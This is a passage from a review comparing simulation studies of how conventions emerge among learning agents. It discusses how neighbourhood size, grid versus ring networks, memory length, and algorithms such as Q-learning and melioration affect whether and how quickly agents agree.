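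Villatoro and colleagues' HCR agents remembered five plays, so a dependant needed more mismatches before it followed. This longer memory may have contributed to the agents' failures, but that is an inference, since the team did not vary memory length in that study.

### Few neighbours or many

The second conflict concerns only very small neighbourhoods. Mukherjee and colleagues compared agents that had four neighbours with agents whose neighbourhoods covered, by their definition of distance, about 27%, 82% and 100% of the other agents. On the ring lattices of Villatoro and colleagues, extra neighbours stopped helping once a neighbourhood reached about 30% of the population. The three larger sizes on the grid should therefore differ little, which is what Mukherjee and colleagues found.

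Villatoro and colleagues found that larger neighbourhoods helped on ring lattices at both the 90% and 100% thresholds, so the choice of threshold does not explain the disagreement. The payoff criterion that Mukherjee and colleagues used probably did not create their result either, because their Q-learners could meet it only if almost everyone agreed. Measuring both payoffs and the share of agents who agreed in the same runs would have tested this.

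Mukherjee and colleagues thought agents in small neighbourhoods agreed faster because they played repeatedly with the same few partners. They did not test this separately, because shrinking the neighbourhood both increased repetition and lengthened paths. Passaro and colleagues came closer to isolating repetition when they reshuffled the links among their simulated Llama agents, which then no longer agreed on "old" or "young". Repetition can therefore determine whether agents agree at all, at least if they respond as Llama does. Agents based on the other three models agreed fastest when everyone could meet, so the effect of having few neighbours depends partly on how agents respond to their encounters.

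The shape of the network probably matters as well. A distance of 15 covers all of Mukherjee's 15-by-15 grid only if the edges wrap round, which would put the two most distant agents 14 links apart. In a ring of the same 225 agents with four neighbours each, the greatest distance would be 56 links. An agent on the grid can therefore have few partners without being very far from anyone.

Local disagreements are also easier to resolve on a grid than on a ring. An agent at the corner of a square block of B players has two neighbours playing B and two playing A, so a little bad luck can make it switch to A. An A player beside a straight edge of the block has three A neighbours and only one B neighbour, so it has good reason to keep playing A. The block therefore loses its corners and shrinks. On a ring, the border between A and B players has no such tendency to move in one direction.

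This would explain why quick local agreement helped on the grid but delayed full agreement on rings. It also fits Krapivsky and Redner's simulations, in which agreement time grew much more slowly with population size on a two-dimensional grid than on a line. It is still an inference, because neither Mukherjee's team nor Villatoro's ran the same learners on both grids and rings.

The result of Yu and colleagues provides little evidence about whether long paths slow agreement. Their networks were close to random, so even agents with four neighbours were only a few links from anyone else, and adding neighbours mainly gave each agent more encounters per step.

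### Melioration learning on rings

*The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) used a separate model in which both repetition and distance had visible effects. Psychologists developed melioration learning to describe how people and animals choose between repeated rewards. In Zschache's version, an actor keeps the average of all the payoffs each action has earned and chooses the action with the higher average, except for 10% of choices, which are random. The actor doesn't know the payoffs in advance or see what its partners do.

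Zschache simulated 1,000 groups of 50 actors for each setting. In the version closest to the matching game, two actors earned 10 each if they chose the same action, whichever it was, and nothing otherwise. Isolated pairs settled down after about 100 interactions. But on a ring where each actor had two neighbours, groups split into stable clusters with different conventions.

| Partners per actor on the ring | Outcome after 1,000 rounds |
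|---|---|
| 2 | Stable clusters |
| 20 | About half the groups agree |
| 40 or more | All groups agree |

Replacing local links with random ones also helped when actors had ten partners, but not when they had two, because rewiring such a sparse network often broke it into separate pieces.

These results support the finding that larger neighbourhoods help on rings. They may also avoid the problem in Yu's comparison, where agents with more neighbours had more encounters. Zschache's published sample code draws 50 pairs per round. If the program did this for every neighbourhood size, each actor had about two encounters per round regardless of how many neighbours it had, so the advantage of larger neighbourhoods came from whom it met.

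The stable clusters differ from the results of Kittock and Delgado, whose rings reached 90% agreement, though slowly. Zschache explains that an actor at the border between two clusters matches one neighbour and mismatches the other whichever action it chooses, so it gains nothing by switching. However, HCR agents at a border are in the same position, and their borders still move.

Memory probably explains the difference. An actor deep inside an A cluster has an average payoff of about 9.5 for A and 0.5 for B, because its neighbours each play B 5% of the time. If the border then reaches this actor, both actions start to yield 5 on average. The average for A falls towards 5 and the average for B rises towards 5, so A usually stays ahead however long the actor waits. An HCR agent with a short memory soon forgets the payoffs it received inside the cluster, and chance can then move the border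 past it. Zschache did not test a version in which actors forget past payoffs.

The deadlock also depends on the conventions being equally good choices for an agent unsure what its partner will do. When one was better, every group on the ring eventually settled on it.

### Results that recur

Both studies that compared the learning algorithms found Q-learning fastest, followed by WoLF-PHC and then fictitious play. Mukherjee and colleagues tested them on a grid, and Yu and colleagues on a small-world network. The second study is not fully independent of the first, because it used the same three algorithms and the same learning rate of 0.1 for Q-learning and fictitious play. The order held when the network changed and voting was added, but any peculiarity in how the first team set up fictitious play could have carried over.

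Yu and colleagues suggest that fictitious play is slow because agents need a long time to estimate how often their neighbours choose each action. Neither team tested this explanation by changing how quickly agents discount old observations.

Zschache offers a partial check by comparing two different algorithms, melioration and the Roth–Erev model. A Roth–Erev actor chooses each action roughly in proportion to its total past reward, so if A has earned 600 points and B 400, it chooses A about 60% of the time. A melioration actor chooses the action with the higher average reward 95% of the time. In some games, pairs using Roth–Erev needed more than 10,000 interactions to settle, while pairs using melioration needed about 100. Rules that commit to the better-looking action therefore seem to produce agreement sooner than rules that shift gradually, which fits the finding that Q-learning was faster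 than WoLF-PHC. It does not explain why fictitious play, which also commits to one action, was the slowest of all.

Agents also take longer to agree when they have more actions to choose from. This holds for both the collective learners of Yu and colleagues and the pairwise learners in Villatoro Segura's thesis. Neither study separates the effect of rival local conventions from the effect of agents learning less from each mismatch.

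Yu and colleagues also cite Sen and Sen (2010) as evidence that the number of actions matters. That study measured how quickly norms emerged on scale-free, complete and ring networks as the population size and number of actions changed. It is not fully independent either, since Sandip Sen also worked on the experiments by Mukherjee's and Villatoro's teams.

Yu and colleagues list Sen and Sen among the studies showing that a robust norm can emerge when agents play random neighbours on a network. This isn't evidence that Sen and Sen's scale-free populations reached unanimity, because the same list includes both papers in which Villatoro's team reported that scale-free populations failed to agree fully.

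Three of the teams also found that chance decides between equally good conventions. Left and right won about equally often in the studies by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, and about as many of Zschache's well-connected groups chose A as chose B.
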